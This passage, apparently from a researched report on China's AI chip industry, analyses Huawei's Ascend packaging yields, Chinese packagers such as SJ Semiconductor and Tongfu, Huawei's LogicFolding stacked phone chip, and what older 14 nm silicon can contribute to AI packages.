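Assembly can fail too. A die may sit slightly out of place, a joint may not form, or the package may warp because silicon and resin expand by different amounts as they heat and cool. The packager then usually loses the good dies and the memory.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages survive assembly, which would reduce the 30 packages in the example above to 24, still far more than the 9 without splitting the die. In this example, splitting the die gives more working chips from the same silicon as long as more than 30% of the packages survive. For a company short of memory, however, an 80% yield means using five sets of HBM to get four working packages.

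Adding parts makes assembly harder. The 910C has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If the ten parts fail independently, an overall yield of 80% means that each is attached successfully 97.8% of the time. With 20 parts and the same success rate per part, the yield would fall to 64%.

TSMC has brought the yield of its largest packages above 98%, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026). A package with ten parts would need a success rate of 99.8% per part to reach that yield.

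### Huawei's packages from the 910C to the 970

Huawei first reduced the amount of processor silicon in its package and plans to increase it later. The 910C's two dies total 1,330 mm², but many 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies total only 800 mm². Huawei probably chose smaller dies for their yield. According to Epoch AI, the purported photograph of the 950PR also shows what appear to be separate input and output dies on either side of the two processor dies. Moving input and output to separate dies leaves more of each processor die for arithmetic.

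The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C almost entirely because it uses less processor silicon. Both chips have a TPP of about 10 per square millimetre of that silicon.

Huawei's planned fourfold gain comes in two doublings, first with the Ascend 960 and then with the 970. The 960 stays on N+3, so only the 970 is likely to benefit from N+4's 20% gain in density. If computing power grows in step with the number of transistors, Huawei needs 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much processor silicon in the 970 as in the 950:

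| | 910C | 950 | 960 | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| SMIC process | – | N+3 | N+3 | probably N+4 |
| Computing power (950 = 1) | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Processor silicon | 1,330 mm² | 800 mm² | about 1,600 mm² (estimate) | about 2,700 mm² (estimate) |

Higher clock speeds, or a design that gives more of the die to arithmetic, would reduce the last two figures.

Huawei could reach a total die area of 2,700 mm² with seven dies of 400 mm², four of 665 mm² or just over three of the largest possible size, about 850 mm². At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only about 8% of the 850 mm² dies would work, compared with 30% of the 400 mm² dies. But seven dies need more links than three, and each extra die is another part that can fail in assembly. Data may also have to pass through several links to cross the package.

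The package also needs more memory bandwidth. Huawei plans to raise it from 4 terabytes per second on the 950DT to 14.4 on the 970. That will require faster memory stacks, more of them, or both, and the stacks have to fit around the processor dies.

### Nvidia uses the same method on better dies

Many assessments of the export controls have treated packaging as a way around them. *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a column published by the Washington think tank CSIS about two years after the first controls, argued that less capable chips working together can "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

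Several smaller dies could plausibly match a better chip if the performance target is fixed. At the 950's computing power per square millimetre, Huawei would need about 1,580 mm² of processor silicon, or four of the 950's dies, to equal the H100's TPP. The four dies would draw four times as much power as one, though, because joining dies doesn't make the transistors more efficient.

The chips that Chinese firms are trying to match are also improving, however. Nvidia already joins two dies of nearly the maximum size, and TSMC is enlarging its packages quickly. The industry measures packages in reticles, one reticle being the area a machine can print in one exposure. In April, TSMC (2026) said it was producing 5.5-reticle packages and planned to make 14-reticle ones in 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks. A 9.5-reticle version is due in 2027, according to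 Converge Digest.

The largest silicon interposer that China's SJ Semiconductor mass-produces measures about 3 reticles, or some 2,550 mm². If the estimate above is right, the 970's processor dies alone would not fit on it. In the first half of 2026, SJ Semiconductor finished developing a process for 6-reticle packages with silicon bridges. A package that size would also have room for the memory, but the company still has to bring customers' products onto the process and prove that it works in high-volume production.

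Nvidia's silicon also has twice the transistor density of N+3. Ten 800 mm² dies of it would have about five times as many transistors as the 970 in the estimate above. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200 arrived. Packaging can thus help Huawei reach performance levels that Nvidia has already passed, but it cannot close the gap while Nvidia adds silicon just as fast.

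### SJ Semiconductor

SMIC and the packaging company JCET founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014 in Jiangyin, near Shanghai. The United States put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC sold its stake in 2021 for about $400 million, but the two companies still work closely, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

In 2.5D packaging, dies are placed side by side on an interposer. SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of China's market for this packaging in 2024 and about 8% of the world market, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). One customer accounted for 74% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025. The prospectus identifies the customer only as "customer A", so the revenue cannot be tied to a particular AI chip.

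Packages with several dies brought in 5% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in 2022 and more than half by mid-2025. Growth has since slowed sharply, with revenue from these packages rising only 2.6% year on year in the first half of 2026, to about 1.8 billion yuan. Revenue from bumping and testing wafers rose 13.6% over the same period. SJ Semiconductor reports strong demand but a tight supply of core materials for packages with several dies. A shortage of processor dies or HBM at its customers could also slow growth. TSMC, by contrast, expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Design & Reuse.

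SJ Semiconductor is building two plants, one in Jiangyin for 9.8 billion yuan and one in Shanghai for about 10 billion. The Shanghai plant will stack dies vertically. The company says its interposer packaging matches the world's best. That is hard to accept for the largest packages, given the difference between 3 and 5.5 reticles. The company's half-year report doesn't give a yield for its largest packages, and its revenue doesn't show how many it makes.

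### Tongfu and the AMD licence

Tongfu Microelectronics gained much of its experience with advanced processors from AMD. In 2016, AMD sold Tongfu an 85% stake in two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. A Chinese state fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the capital.

The deal included a licence to AMD's packaging technology. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, found the licence's terms in Tongfu's filing with China's securities regulator. The licence is permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free, and it would continue if AMD sold its remaining 15% stake. The plants may use the technology for any customer, but only at those two sites, and they cannot transfer the licence.

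Export controls on new technology cannot remove the technology Tongfu already has. But Tongfu's licence may matter less for AI chips than its terms suggest. According to Wilcox, it covers basic processes that advanced packaging builds on. AMD has TSMC package its MI300X accelerator, so Tongfu did not simply inherit AMD's method of joining large AI dies.

The link to Huawei is also unproven. In its filing, Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer. But Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu had used AMD's technology for anyone else, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips.

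Tongfu may have gained more from years of work for a demanding customer than from the licence. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from their joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* cites Chinese reports that the Penang plant has qualified a package with several 3 nm dies. AMD also depends on Tongfu. Wilcox argues that no other supplier could take over this volume for AMD's main processors, so US sanctions on Tongfu would hurt AMD too.

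### Other packagers and their suppliers

JCET is one of the world's three largest companies that package and test chips for others. According to TrendForce, it is speeding up mass production of XDFOI, its technology for joining chiplets in AI processors. Huatian, another large Chinese packager, is spending about 10 billion yuan on a second phase of its advanced packaging plant, partly to bring 2.5D packages into mass production sooner. China therefore has several possible suppliers, but SJ Semiconductor's 2024 market share suggests that the others made few packages of this type that year.

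Packaging does not need the lithography machines that China lacks. SJ Semiconductor is testing resin-based interposers as an alternative to silicon ones, and their finest lines are 2 micrometres wide with 2-micrometre gaps. This 4-micrometre pitch (line plus gap) is more than 120 times the tightest pitch on SMIC's N+3 process.

Some other tools are harder to get. Epoch AI lists the machines needed for stacking dies, and interposers require many of the same steps. US controls cover the machines that line through-silicon vias and fill them with copper, which come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. They also cover Lam's machines for etching the via holes, but not Tokyo Electron's. Wafer-thinning tools, which are mostly Japanese, face limited restrictions. The controls don't cover the machines that cut wafers, attach them to temporary carriers and inspect the results.

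These exemptions help a company on the Entity List less, because it can need a licence even for ordinary American goods. SJ Semiconductor warns investors that production could suffer if its suppliers cannot keep getting licences and Chinese substitutes arrive too slowly. It is testing Chinese materials, as well as Chinese grinding and cutting machines, some of which are already in trial production. Liao also lists high-end substrates and interposer capacity among China's remaining gaps. A shortage of either would limit how many large packages China could make, even if SMIC could supply enough dies.

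## Can stacking layers of logic replace finer transistors?

Every die that Huawei places beside another makes the package larger. In the longer term, it plans to stack layers of logic. He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, presented its method, LogicFolding, at the ISCAS circuits conference in May 2026. LogicFolding splits one circuit between two layers of silicon and bonds the layers together, which fits more transistors into each square millimetre and shortens the wires between them.

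LogicFolding belongs to a broader idea that He Tingbo's *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) calls Tau scaling. Chipmakers have usually measured progress by the size of transistors. He Tingbo wants to measure it by the time (written with the Greek letter tau) that a signal or piece of data needs at every level, from a transistor switching to a data centre finishing a job. Smaller transistors are one way to save time, and shorter wires are another. Huawei also calls this the Tau Scaling Law, but it is closer to a target. In May, He Tingbo presented annual improvement rates, from 1.3-fold for phones to 10-fold for AI, as experience from production. In the revised paper of 3 July, which ZeR0 translated into Chinese in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (2026), the same rates are expectations for the next decade.

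### How folding shortens wires

Between two ticks of a processor's clock, a signal has to travel from one storage element through a series of logic gates to the next storage element. The slowest of these routes, the critical path, limits the clock speed. Much of the delay on modern chips comes from the wires. A longer wire has more resistance and takes more charge to switch, so its delay grows roughly with the square of its length. Designers break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, which take up space and use power.

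Folding a square circuit in half would shrink each side to 1/√2, or 71%, of its length, so typical wires would be about 29% shorter. Huawei's first folded phone chip, which it called the Kirin 2026 during development, falls somewhat short of that. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the chip's fastest core takes up 62.5% as much area as its predecessor's. The square root of 0.625 is 0.79, which implies wires about 21% shorter. Huawei says wires are 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026).

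### Why the spacing of the bonds matters

Memory makers already stack dies in HBM, and AMD's 3D V-Cache bonds a separate die of extra cache (fast memory for data in frequent use) to the processor. In both cases, each die holds complete blocks that exchange data over a fixed set of connections, so engineers can design the dies largely independently. Memory also runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better. LogicFolding, by contrast, is supposed to split individual blocks, so that gates on the same critical path can lie on different layers.

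How finely designers can cut depends on the distance between connections. Solder bumps are too far apart, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two layers directly. Halving the spacing gives four times as many connections in the same area. The last column below divides the 113 million transistors that SMIC's N+3 process fits on a square millimetre by the number of connections:

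| Connection | Spacing | Connections per mm² | Transistors per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor's finest solder bumps | 20 μm | 2,500 | 45,000 |
| Kirin 2026 | 1.5 μm | 444,000 | 250 |
| Kirin 2027 test chips | 1 μm | 1,000,000 | 113 |
| Huawei's plan for the next three years | 0.72 μm | 1,930,000 | 59 |

With one connection for every 45,000 transistors, designers can only move whole blocks to another layer, but with one for every 250, they can divide a block into small groups of gates. The Kirin 2026 has about 50 million connections, but TrendForce reports that only 10–15% carry signals. That is roughly one signal connection for every 2,000 transistors, far too few for designers to choose a layer freely for every gate.

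He Tingbo also compares the spacing of the bonds with that of the wires they connect to. On the Kirin, the bonds are 1.5 μm apart and the top wires 0.72 μm apart, a ratio of about 2.1. If the bonds are much further apart than the wires, signals have to travel sideways to reach one, which adds back some of the wire length that folding saved. Huawei considers folding worthwhile at ratios below about 3. At a ratio of 1 the detour practically disappears, which explains the 0.72 μm target for bond spacing.

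Each crossing also adds some resistance and capacitance, so a fold helps only where it saves more delay than it adds. He Tingbo thinks folds meet that condition for memory and for the critical paths of phone chips, but not yet for every circuit. Design software is another obstacle. It has to treat two dies as one circuit and allow for differences between them, because their wafers may come from separate batches or even different processes.

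### Huawei's measurements

The Kirin 2026 went on sale as the Kirin 9050 Pro, first in a tri-fold phone in September 2026 and then in the most expensive Mate 90 models in October. Huawei compares it with the Kirin 9030 Pro, a flat chip that it says uses the same process:

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² of footprint | 155 million | 238 million | +54% |
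| Top clock speed of the fastest core | 2.75 GHz | 3.1 GHz | +13% |
| Core voltage at equal performance | 1.1 V | 0.9 V | −18% |
| Core power at equal performance | – | – | −41% |

In May, Huawei described the last result as a 41% gain in power efficiency. The July revision corrected this to 41% less power at equal performance. That is a larger gain, because the core does 1.69 times as much work per unit of energy (1 ÷ 0.59). But a phone can't get the full benefit of both improvements at once, because Huawei measured the higher clock speed at 1.1 V and the power saving at 0.9 V.

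Most of the saving comes from the lower voltage. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 1.1 to 0.9 V cuts power to 67% of its previous level. Power also falls in proportion to clock speed, and the core matched its predecessor at a 9% lower clock speed, according to 李 in *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*. Together, these reductions bring power to 0.67 × 0.91 = 0.61 of its previous level, which accounts for 39 percentage points of the 41% saving. Shorter wires therefore helped mostly by leaving signals time to spare, which let the core run at a lower voltage.

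The lower clock speed also means that the new core does about 10% more work per cycle. Part of that gain may come from faster caches, which folding helps make possible. Ordinary improvements to the core's design could explain the rest, so Huawei's comparison does not isolate the effect of folding.

### What the teardowns found

Photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show that the Kirin 9050 Pro has two dies of the same size, about 121 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The unstacked Kirin 9030S measured 122 mm². Huawei kept the footprint nearly the same and roughly doubled the silicon area instead of making a smaller chip.

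The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die holds cache and input and output circuits, and appears to use the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die to the package below, and the clear space required around them takes up 8% of the die's usable area.

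Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asked how much logic the chip stacks if the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. Bùi notes that each major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, the execution units sit on the upper die, and their caches lie directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. The core is therefore split across the two dies, but the split mainly separates logic from memory.

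That fits Huawei's explanation. Xu Songyu, who manages its phone chips, gave the route between a processor core and its caches as a typical critical path. He Tingbo called the first version "deliberately conservative" because it folds only selected critical paths. The Kirin 9050 Pro divides its circuits between layers much more finely than AMD's cache stacking does, but it provides little evidence about stacking one dense layer of arithmetic circuits on another, which an AI chip would need to multiply its computing power. The idea has still attracted interest outside China. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents.

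Huawei reports that the finished chip gains 23% in tasks that use several processor cores and 40% in graphics (王, 2026, *从回归到持续迭代*). Bùi calls the results of Geekerwan's analysis impressive. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, estimates that the chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three. Gains for whole phones are weaker evidence about folding, because Huawei claims 31% for the Mate 90 Pro Max and 27% for the standard Mate 90, which has an unfolded Kirin 9030. Each figure is a comparison with a different earlier model.

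### Why 155 million is also 113 million

Huawei and Epoch AI give very different densities for the same flat process because they count differently. The revised paper uses this formula:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Each gate pitch along a row of cells has room for two transistors, one of each type. SemiAnalysis's laboratory measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm on N+3, which gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, counting every place where a transistor could go. That is almost the same as Huawei's figure of 155 million.

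Real circuits leave some places empty. A logic gate with two inputs, for example, has four transistors but takes up three gate pitches, because one pitch separates it from its neighbour. Its density is 4 ÷ (3 × 57 nm × 228 nm), or 103 million per square millimetre. Storage elements are denser, and SemiAnalysis's mix of the two comes to 113 million, the figure that Epoch AI uses. Huawei says its phone chips use 68% of the available area, and 68% of 155 million is 105 million. The 155 million figure is useful for comparing Huawei's chips with one another, but it is about 37% higher than Epoch AI's.

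### Why two layers give 1.5 times the density

By Huawei's formula, two full layers of N+3 would reach 310 million transistors per square millimetre, or 155 million per layer. The Kirin 2026 reaches 238 million, so its additional layer contributes 83 million, a little over half of what a full layer would.

The teardown explains part of the shortfall. N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2, so a full layer of N+2 would add 155 ÷ 1.22 = 127 million. Subtracting the 8% lost to vertical connections leaves 117 million. Even a completely filled lower die would bring the total to only 272 million, or 1.75 times the flat chip. Huawei's second layer adds 83 million of the possible 117 million. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from folding only selected paths and from the input and output circuits, which cannot be packed as tightly as logic. The estimate is rough, because Huawei's formula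 describes logic cells and the lower die is mostly cache.

The stacked chip's 238 million transistors per square millimetre are spread over two layers, so each layer has 119 million per square millimetre, 23% less than the flat chip. SMIC has to process twice the wafer area to give Huawei 54% more transistors.

### "Equivalent to 1.4 nm"

Huawei says that by 2031 its chips will match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. According to Epoch AI, the roadmap shows density rising slowly from 238 million transistors per square millimeter in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jumping to 400 million in 2031. He Tingbo's paper projects only a rise "toward" 400 million between 2026 and 2035.

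Two layers of N+3 cannot reach that density because their limit is 310 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that a future N+4 process would be about 21.5% denser than N+3, which would raise the two-layer limit to 377 million. Huawei would therefore need a third layer or a process beyond N+4, and would also have to fold nearly the whole chip. Xu Songyu named more layers as one possible direction but gave no number.

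If Huawei manages to stack layers of logic, its density claim is plausible. The claimed 400 million transistors per square millimeter is about 290 million by Epoch AI's way of counting. TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, A16, has a little over 250 million on a single layer.

But Huawei is comparing its stack with a single layer of another company's silicon. TechSoda reports that SemiAnalysis made this objection and applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks a 2 nm layer on a 3 nm one. The result was 460 million, more than Huawei's target for 2031.

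Density per footprint also doesn't measure most of the benefits chipmakers pay for in a new process. Transistors from a 1.4 nm process use less energy than the 5–7 nm-class transistors Huawei would still be using. The factory also prints them all in one layer, while SMIC would have to repeat its multiple patterning steps for every layer of Huawei's stack. Epoch AI expects the stack to be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than a flat 1.4 nm chip.

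Huawei has become more careful about the comparison. At a briefing in October, it did not name an equivalent process for the Kirin 9050 Pro, as 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* noted. When asked how many generations folding could make up for, Xu Songyu told 王 only that different technical routes might reach the same place at some point.

### Yields multiply

Huawei's process bonds whole wafers before cutting them into dies, so the packager cannot pick out known-good dies first, and a good die may be permanently attached to a bad one. If neither die can be repaired, the stack works only if both dies work.

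The loss is tolerable for a phone chip. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the rate implied by Epoch AI's assumptions, about 73% of 121 mm² dies work. Both dies in a stacked pair work 53% of the time (73% × 73%), the same yield as a flat die with twice the area. Stacking whole wafers gives up the main advantage of small dies. Huawei needs about 2.7 times as much wafer area for each working stacked chip as for a flat 121 mm² chip, before counting bonding failures.

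Yield losses are far greater for AI chips. Bonding whole wafers has the same effect on yield as pairing untested dies at random, so at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 9% of stacks made from two dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work. For 800 mm² dies, Epoch AI estimates that only about 1% of two-layer stacks would work.

These figures are too pessimistic because manufacturers can switch off faulty blocks, as they do on flat chips. They can also build spare rows into cache, so a lower die that is mostly cache should yield better than one full of logic. Existing machines can also pick out tested dies and bond them individually, although Huawei has not chosen that method.

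He Tingbo's paper gives a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy". The figure appears alongside failure and repair rates for vertical connections, so it probably means that spare connections replace faulty ones, not that nearly all finished chips work. In October, Huawei said that it would improve yield together with its partners. Only the top Mate 90 models have the folded chip, which leads an analyst cited by IT之家 to suspect that packaging yield is still low. But Huawei may simply want to reserve its best chip for its most expensive phones.

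### Getting the heat out

Heat from the buried layer has to pass through the other layer to reach the cooling surface. If each layer produced as much heat as a flat chip, twice the heat would have to leave through the same area. Higher temperatures make transistors leak more current and can force the chip to slow down.

He Tingbo answered this objection on 4 September with a paper titled *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*. Her main argument is that a chip spends much of its energy moving data, so shorter wires reduce the heat at its source. 李 gives her measurements at equal performance, and the processor core's power density comes from the July paper:

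| Part of the Kirin 2026 | Power | Power per mm² of footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor (NPU) | −66% | −73% |
| Fastest processor core | −41% | −5.6% |
| Signal processor (DSP) | −25% | +24% |

Graphics power fell by 58%. The signal processor produced more heat per square millimetre because its footprint shrank by 40% and its power fell by less. Huawei says the Kirin 2027 corrects this, with 47% less power than the flat version.

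The NPU's result looks best but depends least on shorter wires. Its power density fell by more than its power, which means its footprint grew by about a quarter. It delivers the same 29 trillion operations per second at a 63% lower clock speed, so it must perform about 2.7 times as many operations per cycle. Using more arithmetic units at a lower speed and voltage (0.55 V instead of 0.85 V) saves power on a flat chip too, if there is room for them, and folding provided that room here. A processor core gains less because much of its work is sequential and cannot be spread over more units.

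Huawei can also use the extra silicon to increase speed. The folded NPU performs 70 trillion operations per second at full speed, but the 66% power saving then no longer applies. He Tingbo acknowledges that Tau is a law about time, not energy, and that a chip may draw more power if it uses all the time it saves to do more computing.

Her other answer is that Huawei avoids folding the circuits that use the most power and staggers hot blocks so that they don't lie on top of each other. This layout is easier in a phone chip, where many blocks are idle at any moment and the total power is perhaps 10 watts. An Ascend draws hundreds of watts, and a large part of each die is arithmetic circuitry that works at the same time. Huawei's phone measurements don't cover stacking an Ascend's two processor dies, which would send the same heat through half the area and leave few cool blocks to place beneath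 the hot ones.

### Folded Ascends and Nvidia's Feynman

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Until then it will gain experience with it on phone chips, whose small dies and large sales volumes suit a new process. Xu Songyu said in October that Huawei had samples of the Kirin 2027 and that all tests so far had met expectations. He Tingbo's paper allows for coarser kinds of stacking in the Ascend line before 2030.

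A folded Ascend will also need a new way to get data in and out. HBM and network links connect along the edges of a processor die. Doubling the length of each side gives four times the area for computing but only twice the edge. Stacking logic on logic worsens the imbalance because it adds computing power without adding any edge. He Tingbo proposes moving memory, power supply and optical links from the edges to the faces of the dies, where the space for connections grows with area. Huawei would have to master both this and folding to keep the extra arithmetic units supplied with data.

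Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies made on TSMC's A16 process. Epoch AI calculates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, almost four times the 137 million in that year's unfolded Ascend 970.

Folding would reduce but not eliminate the difference in 2030. If the Ascend 990 matched the 292 million that Huawei plans for its phone chips that year, it would have about 213 million by Epoch AI's count, less than half the figure for Feynman, which is due two years earlier. Feynman could arrive late or combine A16 with an older process, as AMD combines two processes in the MI450X. But Feynman would have to be two years late for Nvidia to lose its head start in stacking, and even then TSMC's individual layers would be about twice as dense as SMIC's.

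Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Huawei's work a breakthrough for the company but no threat to TSMC, according to 上海证券报's *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读* (2026). He said TSMC had nearly ten years of experience in the field. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the published roadmaps support his view at least until 2030.

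## What can 14-nanometre and older chips contribute to an AI package?

Huawei's packages and stacks use SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers, which are scarce. Chinese factories make far more silicon on older production lines. In an AI package, this older silicon can carry power and data around an advanced processor die, or it can do the computing itself. "Older" here means the 14/16 nm generation and everything before it, although US rules already treat 14 nm logic as advanced.

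### Older silicon around the processor

Several parts of an AI package gain little from a finer process:

| Part | Typical process | What the part needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer | about 65 nm | Dense copper wiring, usually no transistors |
| Power delivery | about 90–180 nm | Transistors that withstand several volts |
| Input/output die | from 16/14 nm to 6 nm | Circuits that can drive signals to other chips |
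| Base die of an HBM stack | 12 nm, 4 nm or the memory maker's own process | Fast logic beneath the memory |

The wires on an interposer are hundreds of nanometres wide, which old lithography machines can print easily. Large packages need a lot of interposer silicon, and China can make it without using its 7 nm lines. Making interposers on an old process does not free any advanced wafers for other uses, because nobody would make them on an advanced process.

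Older processes also suit power delivery. A processor that draws 700 W at 0.8 V needs 875 amperes, and a current that large wastes a lot of energy in the wiring. Designers therefore bring power in at a higher voltage and convert it close to the processor. The higher voltage would destroy transistors made on an advanced process, but older ones with thicker insulation can handle it.

Putting input/output circuits on a separate die made on an older process saves advanced wafers. These circuits, which send signals off a die, barely shrink on a newer process because they have to drive the same external wires. Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, had a 456 mm² processor die made at 7 nm and a 168 mm² input/output die made at 16 nm. If the input/output circuits didn't shrink at all, a single 7 nm die would have measured 624 mm². At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 25% of the smaller dies would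 work, compared with 15% of the larger ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so the same number of 7 nm wafers would give about 2.3 times as many working processors. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, they would give 1.6 times as many.

However, these supporting dies are becoming more demanding. AMD uses TSMC's 3 nm process for the compute dies of its MI350X accelerator and 6 nm for the two dies underneath, which hold cache and handle 8 terabytes per second of memory traffic. TSMC's 6 nm process is about as dense as SMIC's N+3, so AMD's supporting dies are comparable to Huawei's compute dies. A Chinese designer could make similar supporting dies at 14 nm, but they would be larger and use more power.

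In an HBM stack, a base die passes data between the memory dies above it and the processor. Memory makers use very different processes for the base dies of HBM4, the newest generation. SemiAnalysis reports that SK Hynix uses TSMC's 12 nm-class process, Samsung uses its own 4 nm process, and Micron uses a process it developed in-house. Samsung's choice costs more than the other two. SMIC's 14 nm process should therefore be good enough for a Chinese base die, but this would do little to relieve the shortage of memory dies.

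### One H100 or eight V100s

A chip made on an older process can serve as the main processor in an AI package. One example is Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, which TSMC made on a 12 nm process refined from its 16 nm process.

| | One V100 | Eight V100s | One H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Processor silicon | 815 mm² | 6,520 mm² | 814 mm² |
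| Power | 300 W | 2,400 W | 700 W |
| HBM stacks | 4 | 32 | 5 |

Nvidia's DGX-1 was a 60-kilogram server containing eight V100 chips. NVIDIA (2017) rated it at 960 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a maximum power draw of 3,200 W for the whole server, including its other processors, storage and networking.

Running eight V100s instead of one H100 takes another 1,700 W, or about 14,900 kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous use. At 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $1,200 a year, which is small compared with the tens of thousands of dollars an H100 costs.

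Silicon area and memory are bigger problems. Eight V100 dies cover nearly eight reticles, while SJ Semiconductor's largest mass-produced interposer covers three. Three of the dies would fill that interposer and leave no room for memory, so the eight would have to be spread over several packages with slower links between them. The eight V100s also need more than six times as many HBM stacks as the H100. Those stacks are older and slower, but needing so many makes this a very poor way for a Chinese company short of HBM to match an H100.

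Comparing the chips at 16 bits also understates the H100's advantage, because the H100 doubles its speed at 8 bits and the V100's matrix units don't support 8-bit arithmetic. A new 14 nm design could add that support, so this disadvantage comes from the V100's age rather than its manufacturing process.

### How much of the gap is architecture?

The V100 and H100 dies are almost the same size, which makes it possible to split the H100's 7.9-fold lead into three factors:

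- **Density.** The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the V100 has 21.1 billion, a ratio of 3.8.
- **Clock speed.** The H100 runs about 1.2 times as fast.
- **Design.** The remaining factor is 7.9 ÷ (3.8 × 1.2), or about 1.7. The H100 does that much more matrix arithmetic per transistor in each clock cycle.

Density comes from the manufacturing process, and clock speed depends on both process and design. On a logarithmic scale, which is needed because the factors multiply, density accounts for about 64% of the gap, clock speed for 9% and design for 27%.

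A 12 nm design as efficient as the H100's would therefore need about four and a half full-size dies to match the H100, instead of eight. That is still about 3,700 mm² of silicon.

An earlier change in architecture made a much bigger difference. Nvidia's 2017 data sheet also lists the previous DGX-1, whose eight P100 chips performed 170 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The V100 version was 5.6 times as fast, although its process was only slightly better than the P100's 16 nm. Most of the gain came from Tensor Cores, units built for matrix arithmetic. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in every clock cycle. This takes 64 multiply-accumulates, while an ordinary core does one per cycle. Chinese designers working at 14 nm can use matrix units too, but the V100 figures above already include this gain.

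Better design improves energy efficiency much less than it improves speed. The H100 performs 3.4 times as many operations per joule as the V100. TSMC advertised power savings at equal speed of 35% for the step from 16 to 10 nm, 40% from 10 to 7 nm and 30% from 7 to 5 nm. Together, these steps would cut power to 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.27 of its original level, a 3.7-fold saving, so the process alone could explain the whole improvement. Operating conditions differ between real chips, but the calculation suggests that a better design on an old process would recover a good part of the lost speed but little of the lost energy efficiency.

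### Wei Shaojun's proposal

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, wants to make up the difference by changing how the processor connects to its memory. In a speech on 25 November 2025, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he proposed using hybrid bonding to join 14 nm logic to 18 nm DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory. He said the result could be "comparable" to Nvidia's 4 nm chips, a description that covers both the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation.

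The proposal addresses a weakness of AI chips, whose memory bandwidth grows more slowly than their computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. At those rates, speed increases 11 times in five years, but bandwidth increases less than three times.

An HBM stack of the generation used in the H100 sends data over about 1,000 wires, each of which has to run very fast. Bonding memory directly onto the processor allows far more connections, so each can run more slowly. For example, 100,000 connections could carry 6.4 terabytes (51 trillion bits) per second at about 0.5 billion bits per second each. With bonds one micrometre apart, they would take up only a tenth of a square millimetre.

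Shorter wires also use less energy. The Tom's Hardware article *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* gives a figure of 0.05 picojoules per bit for the bonded connections in AMD's 3D V-Cache, a fifth of the UCIe target for links across an interposer. Shorter links do not reduce the additional energy needed to read the memory cells.

The other half of Wei's proposal is what he calls a software-defined chip. Chen (2026) explains in *Nvidia’s future challenger?* that software rearranges the chip's computing units and the paths between them to suit each task. This should keep more of the units in use, but it cannot raise the chip's peak speed.

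### Wei's numbers

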